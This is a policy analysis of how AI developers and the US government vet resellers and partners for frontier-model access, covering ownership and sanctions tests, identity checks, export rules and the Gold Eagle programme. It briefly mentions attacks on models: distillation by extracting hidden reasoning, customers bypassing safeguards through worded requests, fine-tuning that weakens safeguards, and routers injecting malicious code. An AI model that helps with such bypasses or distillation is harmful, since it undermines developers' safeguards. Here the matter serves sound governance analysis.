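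Anthropic is more open about the conditions that onward customers must accept. Its terms for Carahsoft's public-sector buyers forbid an agency to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and limit the agency and its users to supported regions. If Anthropic drops a country from the supported list, the agency normally has six months to stop using Claude there. If the reseller loses its contract, Anthropic has no obligation to accept the agency as a direct customer.

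Customers using Claude on Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, had to accept Anthropic's terms as well as Google's (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic could not see prompts or answers, but it received figures on how much each customer used. It could ask a customer to verify its identity and purpose, and could require Google to suspend the account if Anthropic reasonably believed that the customer was breaking the rules. Customers also had to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their own users followed Anthropic's usage policy.

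This gives Anthropic a contractual claim against a customer it may never deal with, and a way to cut that customer off. It does not oblige Google to check who owns the customer before opening an account. Any such duty would be in the contract between the two companies rather than in the customer's terms. The volume figures could reveal a sudden surge, but a Chinese-owned subsidiary that uses Claude as heavily as neighbouring companies would not stand out.

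Integrators are in a similar position. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind both the customer and its users to the usage policy and the list of supported regions. An integrator that sells a Claude-based product in Europe must therefore deny access to Russian-owned buyers, although it may not normally ask its customers who owns them.

### OpenAI's return to prior approval

OpenAI once reviewed applications built on its models before launch. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and the following month it stopped requiring them to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2025). These changes made it easy to build products on GPT models, including ones that only passed requests along.

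Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required its review and consent for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for apps that use a model for their own features, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). The rule covers model routers, which choose among several models for each request, and AI gateways such as Vercel's.

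A parcel company's support assistant is clearly outside the rule. A chat app that offers a menu of models alongside its own search and file tools is harder to classify. OpenAI could treat it as an integrator because of what it adds, or as a reseller because users can put any question they like to a GPT model.

An approved service must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements, investigate suspected violations and coordinate enforcement with OpenAI, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. These requirements are sensible because the service sees its customers and OpenAI does not. But a router's operator cannot tell from them whether it needs to check customers' identity documents, store prompts or have staff on duty overnight. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, firms that break or circumvent the rules may lose access.

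Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) linked OpenAI's rule change to a campaign that the company disclosed in September. Its operators tried to distil OpenAI's models by extracting the hidden reasoning that the models produce before they answer. Over two days in July, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 such requests. OpenAI later found a related group of more than 15,000 users and says it had neutralised their activity by 28 July. The campaign explains why OpenAI tightened its ban on training competitors, which now also covers anyone who commissions the work or does it for somebody else. It is a weaker reason to vet routers, because Infobae did not report that the requests came through them.

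Both developers have also judged intermediaries by who owns them. OpenAI told SpaceX in August that it intended to stop supplying the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX now owns, but then agreed to continue in December with stronger protections, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Anthropic cut back access for another coding tool, Windsurf, in 2025.

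### Which criteria an outsider could apply

The table compares the Partner Network's conditions with those in other rules and contracts. The last column shows whether a firm or a court could work out the result without asking the developer.

| Criterion | Claude Partner Network | Other rules and contracts | Could an outsider apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Able to contract, with a signatory who can bind the firm | Claude resellers on Bedrock sell through AWS's resale programmes | Yes |
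| Sanctions | Not a restricted party under US, EU or UK rules | Claude on Google's cloud (2024): no access for parties under US sanctions | Yes |
| Place of business | Not incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region | OpenAI: no access, or offer of access, outside listed countries | Yes |
| Ownership | No majority ownership or control from an unsupported region; government stakes disclosed | OpenAI and Google: have sold to Chinese groups' subsidiaries in Singapore | Majority usually, control often not |
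| Security | Reasonable care; breaches reported within 72 hours | OpenAI: routers must meet its safeguard requirements | Only the deadline |
| Anti-bribery record | No conviction or open investigation | Claude on Google's cloud (2024): general duty to obey the law | Convictions yes, investigations often not |
| Duties towards onward customers | No resale right; partner answers for its staff and affiliates | OpenAI: routers investigate violations and help with enforcement | Only in part |
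| Audit | Books and records, until a year after leaving | Anthropic: customers answer reasonable questions about identity and use | Yes for records, less so for "reasonable" questions |
| Change of control | Report within 30 days; Anthropic may end the agreement | OpenAI: moved to end Cursor's supply under SpaceX | The trigger yes, the response no |
| Competing activity | Partners may work with rivals | Anthropic and OpenAI: no training of competing models | Training yes, "competing product" less so |

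The precise criteria mostly concern a firm's identity, while the vague ones concern its conduct. This is partly unavoidable, because Anthropic can check a sanctions list to see whether it may deal with a company, but no list records whether a router investigates abuse properly. Developers could still be more exact. OpenAI, for instance, could set a deadline for routers to respond to abuse reports, just as Anthropic gives partners 72 hours to report a breach.

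Precise criteria also matter less than they appear to as long as the developer keeps the final decision. A firm can meet every condition it can check and still be refused, and it cannot tell whether the developer applied a hidden criterion, had suspicions about its owners or wanted to limit the number of sellers. Competition law treats these reasons differently.

### Programmes for the most dangerous capabilities

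Developers have been more selective, and less explicit about their criteria, with models that are unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws on a scale that threatened security worldwide. Instead of releasing it, the company gave a preview to a small group of organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software first. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the members were mainly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, along with government agencies.

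Schaefer's report named members but gave no criteria for choosing them. The European Commission had tried for weeks to get access and failed, despite four or five meetings with Anthropic. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers while limiting the risk of leaks and the burden of bureaucracy. He pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record as a tester and that the EU's AI Office did not. A proven record is a plausible criterion for government bodies that evaluate models, but this is an outsider's guess, and it does not explain the choice of companies.

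The programme's stated aim suggests a different test, which is whether an organisation runs software that many people depend on. JPMorganChase would pass it, and so would large European banks, which rely on ageing software and were among the most alarmed by Mythos. Yet Schaefer reported that top American banks had access and European ones did not, so the aim alone cannot explain which organisations were members. Part of the reason may be that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. By early June, Anthropic was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

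OpenAI was more open with Europe. In May it began sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, with the AI Office and with European businesses and governments. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, argued that laboratories like OpenAI "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". This argument also suited OpenAI, since a competitor was refusing the Commission at the time. Offering the model to more institutions did not in itself make clear what a business had to prove to get it.

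Organisations with managed access under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber may not pass that access on. A security consultancy that wants to use the programme's models on its clients' systems must therefore qualify as a user itself, and so must any client that wants to run the models.

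## How can an applicant be checked, and what do the checks miss?

Anthropic's identity check asks an organisation for its legal name, address and business registration number. The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's published list of documents does not mention owners, although a company's ownership determines whether Anthropic will deal with it. An employee of a front company could therefore pass with a genuine passport. Anthropic can run the check as part of routine reviews, but it gives no fixed interval for repeating it. It may ask prospective resellers for more, but it has not published what it asks for.

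### Finding the owner

A buyer can set up a shell company, which has no real business of its own, online within days for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. International anti-money-laundering rules require the firms that sell such companies to identify the real owner. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported how thousands of these firms responded to emails from fictitious consultants asking for a company.

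In 2010–11 the researchers made 7,146 approaches, and 616 of them (8.7%) produced an offer of an untraceable company, with no identity document required. Among the sellers that replied, the share was 22%. When the researchers repeated the exercise in 2020–21, 10% of approaches produced such an offer. The pool of sellers had changed, so the small increase may not be meaningful, but there was no visible improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

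A developer can check who owns a reseller in a public register of beneficial owners, but the register may show only what the reseller itself entered. When Britain and the European Union championed these registers in the 2010s, the registers did not require proof. One British entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Better evidence would be the share register of every company in the ownership chain, any shareholders' agreements, and identity documents for the people at the top. Reviewing these documents is slow, and a single share sale can make the findings out of date.

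### Counting indirect stakes

Even with complete ownership records, a developer has to decide how to count indirect stakes. With two 60% stakes in a row, as in the Shenzhen example, the firm at the bottom passes a 50% test if the developer multiplies the stakes (36%) and fails it if the developer counts each majority stake as full ownership (60%).

US sanctions law counts ownership link by link. The United States freezes the assets of "blocked persons". Under the Treasury's 50 Percent Rule, a company is also blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If the Shenzhen company were blocked, its 60% stake would make the holding company blocked too, and the holding company's 60% stake would in turn block the firm at the bottom. The Commerce Department used the same approach in its Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions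 to the subsidiaries of listed firms. That rule counts stakes held by listed parties and by affiliates already covered, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

The two methods' results differ more as the ownership chain gets longer. In a chain of four 60% stakes, the top company's multiplied share is 13%, but it can probably still outvote everyone else at each level. Counting link by link is therefore the better guide to control, and harder to defeat by adding companies.

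Counting ownership link by link can also miss a restricted owner. Suppose a restricted firm owns 30% of a reseller directly and 45% of each of two companies that each own 35% of the reseller. Multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding the results gives the firm 61.5% of the reseller. Under the link-by-link method, neither company is treated as restricted at 45% ownership, so only the direct 30% counts. A developer can close both gaps by refusing any applicant that fails either calculation.

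The American rules add together the stakes of different restricted owners, so holdings of 30% and 20% are enough to trigger them. They apply from 50%, whereas the ownership test that Anthropic announced in 2025 applies only above 50%. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a European company would fail the American test if the Chinese company were restricted. It would pass Anthropic's ownership test but might fail its separate control test.

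The American rules have no such test for control, so they are narrower than Anthropic's on this point. A company is not automatically blocked if a sanctioned person owns 49% of its shares and can appoint its board, although the Treasury warns that the company may be acting as a go-between.

Checking an applicant's name against government lists can miss subsidiaries of listed companies, because the lists do not name every subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule would require American exporters to investigate ownership themselves, but the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

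### Location

A developer can compare an applicant's registered address with a company register once, at admission, and can automatically check internet addresses and payment details each time the account is used. Relay services get past the automatic checks by renting servers in the United States. A subsidiary in Singapore passes both kinds of check because it is located there.

A test based on the location of the parent's headquarters would catch the subsidiary without any ownership percentages. The US export rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips uses one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers computing power supplied to companies if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The test can miss a reseller that has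 no parent. If three Chinese companies each own a third of a Singapore reseller, it arguably has no parent, although a rule that adds their stakes together would exclude it. A group can also move its headquarters abroad and leave its engineers where they were.

### Security

A firm can prove a good deal about its own security with an outside auditor's certificate, typically renewed each year, or with the results of a test attack. Neither shows how the firm treats the traffic it carries for others.

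Researchers have tested intermediaries by sending traffic through them and watching what happened. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a test by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, in which nine injected malicious code and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. Another team studied 39 reseller endpoints and found that some shared stored prompts further up the chain, a sign that apparently separate sellers depended on the same hidden supplier.

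Most of the 428 routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and online communities, so the failure rates are weak evidence about a company like CloudKeeper. A developer could test authorised resellers the same way, by buying access as an ordinary customer, including decoy credentials in its requests and seeing whether anyone uses them.

Any test of the model behind an applicant's service would have to be repeated. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial sellers and warned that tests over a limited period cannot establish whether a seller later switches models. Of the 17 sellers it identified, 11 ran on open-source software, mainly OneAPI and its derivative NewAPI, that manages access keys and supports resale. Most disclosed neither a verifiable identity nor their suppliers. An authorised applicant should at least be able to name every firm between itself and the developer.

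### The applicant's own checks on its customers

Before admitting a reseller, a developer can read its written policy on accepting customers and inspect a sample of files. Banks' experience suggests that a written policy is weak evidence.

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports an experiment in which researchers posed as shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. Some of the companies had profiles suggesting corruption or terrorist financing, while others looked harmless. Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but they treated the two groups almost alike. The amount of money on offer made just as little difference, which led the researchers to suspect that staff were following routines rather than weighing risk against reward. The experiment measured replies to emails, and some banks might have refused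 the customer later, but banks decide which documents to request when they reply.

About a third of the replies asking for more documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the investigative journalism network ICIJ. Documents for any representative would have been enough. Anthropic's published list has the same gap.

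The study of company sellers gives some reason to hope that pressure may change what intermediaries do. Sellers in offshore financial centres, which had come under heavy international pressure to tighten their rules, asked for identification more often than sellers in rich countries. A buyer had to approach more than 25 sellers there to find one that asked for no identification, compared with about ten in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the United States, which had promoted the rules abroad, more than 40% of sellers that replied offered an untraceable company. But the pressure has to concern sellers' conduct, because the strictness of the law on paper explained only about 17% of the variation in their behaviour across countries.

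A developer could apply that kind of pressure by posing as a customer, for example a company with a Chinese majority owner, and seeing whether the reseller asks about ownership. Inspecting customer files also helps, but a sample can miss customers who should have been refused. If there are 10 of them among a reseller's 500 customers, a random sample of 50 files has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. Checking the heaviest users instead would improve the odds of finding large-scale distillation.

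An applicant should also be able to report quickly who has access. After the US government's June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to map which users, business units and jurisdictions had been able to access the models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, it also told them to check whether any provider was still routing requests through a secondary platform. A developer could ask an applicant to produce such a map as a drill.

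### Logs and the response to misuse

Calls to a hosted model are recorded under an account, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes using these records to trace harmful AI agents to their operators. When the account belongs to an intermediary, tracing a request to a person depends on the intermediary's logs. A developer can check these logs by choosing a few past requests and asking the intermediary who sent them.

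An intermediary's logs may not include the text of the prompts. OpenRouter, a model router, says that storing prompts and answers is optional for customers, though it does keep data about each request. From that data, an investigator could see that someone sent 40,000 requests overnight, but not whether the requests concerned malware. Requiring every intermediary to store all prompts would help investigators, but it would also create many more copies that could be stolen.

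Privacy law may prevent providers from monitoring individual queries. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that such monitoring affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring model training, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. Measuring how much each customer uses is less intrusive. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, noted that cloud companies already record customers' use for billing. One safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes know-your-customer screening for "users with high output needs".

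Customers can stay below any threshold by splitting their work among accounts, as the people behind the distillation campaigns against Claude did. Heim and Egan anticipated this in their proposal for monitoring computing power and suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that could show cloud companies that a customer near the threshold was also buying heavily from other providers, without revealing the rest of their customer lists. The technique would miss a customer that uses a different name at each company, unless the companies also compare owners or payment details.

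None of these records shows that anyone will act on them. A developer can test this by sending a reseller a mock abuse report at night or on a holiday and timing the response.

### Past record

Applicants usually certify their own record, and a developer can search court judgments, sanctions lists and its own history of closed accounts. A banned operator can get around these checks by setting up a shell company for a few hundred dollars and applying again under the new name. Checking the directors, owners and bank accounts as well as the company makes this harder. Treating a short history as a bad record would exclude honest new businesses.

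An applicant's long, respectable history is weaker evidence than it seems because it leaves out any misconduct that nobody detected. US officials tightened chip export rules in November 2026 amid allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner, had diverted chips to China. If the allegations are true, Megaspeed's partner status did not prevent the diversion.

### Why most refusals can be mistaken

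Even an accurate check can refuse more honest firms than bad ones if few applicants are bad. If 20 of 1,000 applicants were bad, a check that caught 90% of the bad firms and wrongly refused 5% of the honest ones would refuse 18 bad firms and 49 honest ones. About 73% of its refusals would be mistakes, and two of the 933 firms it accepted would be bad.

The share of refusals that are mistakes depends heavily on who applies. Suppose a check refuses 90% of bad applicants and 5% of good ones. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are bad, it refuses 180 of them and 40 good firms, so 18% of its refusals are mistakes. A developer therefore can't judge a refusal by the accuracy of its check alone. Quick refusals may be justified for free credit offers that attract fraudsters, but would be unfair in a programme for established consultancies.

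These figures also optimistically assume that the check distinguishes between good and bad firms better than the banks did. If it did no better, and refused 10% of each, it would turn away 98 good firms to stop two bad ones.

A second review of the 67 refusals, equally accurate and based on fresh evidence, would admit about 47 of the 49 good firms and about two more bad ones. That is about 26 good firms for each bad one, which is a good ratio for a cheap model with modest abilities but perhaps a poor one for a model that can find and exploit software flaws. The evidence must be fresh because a reviewer who looks at the same documents will tend to repeat the same error. Giving the 933 admitted firms a second review would be much worse, because it would wrongly refuse another 47 good firms to catch about two bad ones. Monitoring is a better way to find those two.

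Appeals take less work than reviewing every refusal, but they help only firms that appeal. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Fewer than 4% of bans were appealed, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. For the same period of 2025, Anthropic reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals, an appeal rate of about 5%.

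The figures cover user accounts, many of which probably belonged to fraudsters with no reason to appeal, so they do not show how often bans were mistaken. Resellers have more at stake and would appeal more often, but at the account holders' rate, fewer than two of the 49 wrongly refused firms in the example would ask for a review. A rejected firm also needs to know which check it failed before it can send the missing document, but Anthropic's partner agreement gives it no right to a reason.

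### Matching the checks to the model and the kind of access

A firm that resells a weak model does not need an ownership check. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tightening access as a model's capability and potential for harm increase. People could anonymously use deliberately limited models for learning. More capable research models would require registration, identity checks and a record of use. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and only for vetted purposes with full logging.

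The top tier would be a drastic change, because any Bedrock customer can now use Claude Fable 5.1. It would also apply the same strict rule to a consultancy that tests for software flaws and a parcel company's support assistant if both ran on a frontier model. Capability alone is too blunt a criterion, because it ignores what the intermediary can do with the model.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has published a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means that the access makes the attack easier, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly.

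The matrix was written for outside researchers who test models, and its ratings are described as indicative. Google supported the work. Applying the matrix to intermediaries means matching each one to the closest kind of access, as in the table below. A cloud platform that stores and runs a model belongs in two rows.

| Intermediary | Closest kind of access in the matrix | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts permission |
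|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller, or integrator that only sends prompts | Queries and answers | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Integrator that may fine-tune the model | Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Cloud platform, as holder of the model | Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Cloud platform, as operator of the machines | Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | High | High |

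The reseller's one high rating is for bypassing safeguards. Its customers would do this by wording their requests cleverly, which guards and locks at the reseller's office would not prevent. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new data, allows an integrator to weaken the safeguards themselves. Hurel and colleagues rate write access as the most dangerous kind overall, which supports checking an integrator again before allowing it to fine-tune.

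Unlike customers, researchers who test models for danger need more access as models become more capable. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) suggests giving them only queries and basic information for a minor update, and deeper access when a new model is significantly more capable. A company that both resells and tests a model should therefore have a separate permission for each role.

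Stricter checks also have to be ready when a model is released, because a distiller may switch to it within a day, as MiniMax reportedly did. If an intermediary's old approval automatically covers each new model, checks introduced a month later come too late to prevent this.

### Admission once, or supervision throughout

An intermediary that was fit when it applied can later be sold, hacked or tempted into misconduct. Suppose that 1% of the 931 good firms admitted in the screening example become unfit each year. That would be about nine firms in the first year, compared with the two that the original check missed. A more accurate admission check would not catch those nine, because they became unfit after it.

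Developers are well placed to supervise, because access to a hosted model is easier to withdraw than a physical product. Heim and Egan compared chips with cloud computing in this way. An exporter cannot recall or control a chip after selling it, but a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and shut it off at any time. A reseller's access works like cloud computing, but a platform that stores a copy of the model is more like a chip buyer, because the developer has to trust it to delete the copy when the contract ends.

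The simplest way to keep checking an intermediary is to make its access expire. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, regular reviews of who still has access, a search for dormant accounts and a checklist for ending a partnership. To renew its access, an intermediary must show that it still qualifies, so the developer doesn't have to discover that it no longer does. But renewal can become a formality. Marcus Pleyer, then president of the body that sets international anti-money-laundering rules, complained in 2021 that most banks and their supervisors made sure that "forms are filled in correctly" and did not focus on the real risks.

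Unannounced tests are harder to turn into a routine, and a developer could run them more often on intermediaries that sell its most capable models. The developer also needs penalties short of termination, because cutting off a large reseller may interrupt service for hundreds of customers that did nothing wrong. If termination is the only penalty, the developer has a strong reason to overlook a failure. It could first stop the reseller from adding customers, then withdraw the most capable models, and end the contract if the problem continues. Deliberate resale to an excluded buyer would justify ending the contract immediately.

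## What can a government require, and how has it chosen who gets access?

A developer can decide only who gets its own models, but a government can set conditions for every seller in a published rule. A government can also write to one developer and name the organisations that may use a particular model. The United States has tried both since 2024. It shelved its two most ambitious sets of rules before companies had to comply with most of them, and in 2026 officials began approving users of the most capable models by name.

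### Rules that any company could read

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers run know-your-customer checks on their foreign customers. A provider would have recorded each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would also have verified the customer's beneficial owners, who included anyone with substantial control over the customer or at least 25% ownership. The check would therefore have revealed an investor with a 30% stake, which is too small to count under Anthropic's majority-ownership test.

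The proposal would also have required American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, and to stop supplying any that did not. But the proposal applied only to services on which customers can run software of their choice, such as rented servers. AWS would probably have had to identify the foreign holders of the accounts through which people use Bedrock, while Anthropic would probably not have had to identify foreign customers who bought from it directly.

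Commerce took comments on the proposal until April 2024 but appears never to have issued a final rule. The provisions on foreign resellers carried out an order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The basic duty to identify foreign customers comes from a separate order that Trump issued at the end of his first term, so Commerce could still revive that part.

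Commerce also set criteria for the data centres where models run. In October 2024 it created an authorisation that a data-centre company could apply for once. American exporters could then ship the company advanced chips without a separate licence for each order, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, it aimed to keep advanced models from malicious actors while giving secure and responsible firms abroad access to them.

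Under the rule, a cloud company from the United States or one of 18 close allies could earn a status that let it build data centres in much of the world without a licence for each shipment. Several of the conditions were numerical, so a company could calculate whether it met them. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and those allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company had to keep at least half in the United States. All companies with this status also had to meet security standards modelled on those for US government cloud services.

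Some buyers in the allied group also had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, renting out computing power over the internet counted as a transfer. Otherwise, a buyer could have kept all its chips in Spain and rented them to anyone online. For shipments with more computing power than about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, Commerce had to receive the certificate before the first delivery.

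The rule also controlled model weights, the learned numbers that make up a working copy of a model. A platform generally needed a licence to store the weights of an advanced closed model abroad, and Commerce would refuse one by default for any country outside a short list of allies. The control did not cover customers who only sent prompts, because they never received the weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In May 2026, Congress's audit office concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. National Law Review pointed out that, as of July 2026, Commerce had never formally removed the original rule from its regulations. Commerce could therefore resume enforcement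 without writing a new rule. It planned to publish a replacement by the end of September 2026 that would formally rescind the old one.

Commerce has kept some published criteria for chips. Since 2023 it has applied a headquarters test to certain exports, so a Chinese group's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence. According to Hogan Lovells, it confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied after the AI Diffusion rule ended. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chip sales to China and Macau. Applicants must provide nine certifications, and cloud companies must promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips. The rule took effect without prior public comment, so even published rules can surprise companies.

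The remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this test to rented computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule targets firms that rent chips to build or run their own models, so it presumably would not cover the Singapore subsidiaries that bought finished AI services from OpenAI and Google.

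De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, explains a weakness of published thresholds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Earlier American proposals identified dangerous models by the computing power used in training, because developers can measure it and know it in advance. But developers can avoid such a threshold by staying just below it, training more efficiently or cheaply improving a finished model. Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly, but a developer may not know the result until training ends.

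### Choosing partners by name

On 2 June 2026, Trump adopted a capability test in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), telling officials to develop a classified method of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else, then work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access.

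The order lists no criteria for trusted partners, only the purposes of selecting them, which are secure innovation and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate passage on access to security tools mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but told PBS News that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent".

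Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a compulsory power by sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick acted after Amazon raised concerns about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and, in the administration's view, Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Amazon was in an unusual position because it both distributes Claude and sells competing models.

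Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and had 90 minutes to comply, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The company said the technique it had seen found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too (Anthropic). Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. These claims do not directly contradict each other, since the demonstration may have been trivial while the model was still worth stealing access to.

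On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. This removed the need to know each user's nationality, because it was enough that their employer was listed. The exemption did not extend to the listed organisations' customers, so a security consultancy on the list could not have relied on it to give a foreign client access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

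Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, stayed unavailable while the less restricted Mythos 5 returned. This was probably because officials could list the few organisations that used Mythos, whereas Anthropic had released Fable to the general public.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, but only to a small group of partners. According to Combs, in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, OpenAI said the government had requested the limit and that the company had told officials which partners were taking part. It described the limit as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. The administration cleared a broad launch less than two weeks later, on 8 July.

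The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned to general use, but even without the licence requirement, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions in July, according to National Law Review.

### Is taking part voluntary?

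On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearing house for software flaws that Trump had ordered in June. The White House (2026) described a system for collecting reports of flaws, checking them and getting the flaws repaired in order of urgency, but did not mention choosing who may use a model.

Four days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a very different role for Gold Eagle. It cited a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was using Gold Eagle to dictate which organisations got access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, now needed government approval. The White House said that participation was "voluntary".

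Both accounts could be partly true if a developer is free to stay out of the programme but needs approval for each partner once it joins. Two anonymous sources are limited evidence, but Lutnick's annex shows the government had already approved a list of Anthropic's customers. OpenAI's statement is weaker support, because a company can tell officials who is on a list without needing their permission. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still considered important questions about Gold Eagle unresolved at the end of July.

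The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June directive changed what "voluntary" meant. Developers had just seen the government force a competitor's product off the market, so a request carried an implied threat. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests the company would not have chosen it. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cooperate, including its work for the government, and nobody has published evidence that an official threatened it.

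### The framework and the list

In early August the White House presented the finished framework to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together its contents from sources and press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said the framework did not clearly define either condition. Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review they must keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access.

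The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models whose developers can claim government approval. They may be right, since large buyers often treat an official review as a sign of quality even when it tested only hacking ability. The apparent exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American review could hardly have reached them.

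About 100 organisations had early access by then, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no eligibility criteria. By September membership was highly sought after, but companies seem to have been confused about it, judging by the title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), a coalition from the left and the right wanted it released.

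In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no established criteria for trusted partners. It proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a power-grid operator, for example, could show that it qualified. This would suit the order's purpose better than a list of prominent companies. But officials would still have to decide whether a foreign grid operator counts, and whether a security firm may use the model on behalf of small utilities that could not qualify alone. The second question matters most for intermediaries, because rural hospitals and community banks rarely have staff who could use such a model themselves.

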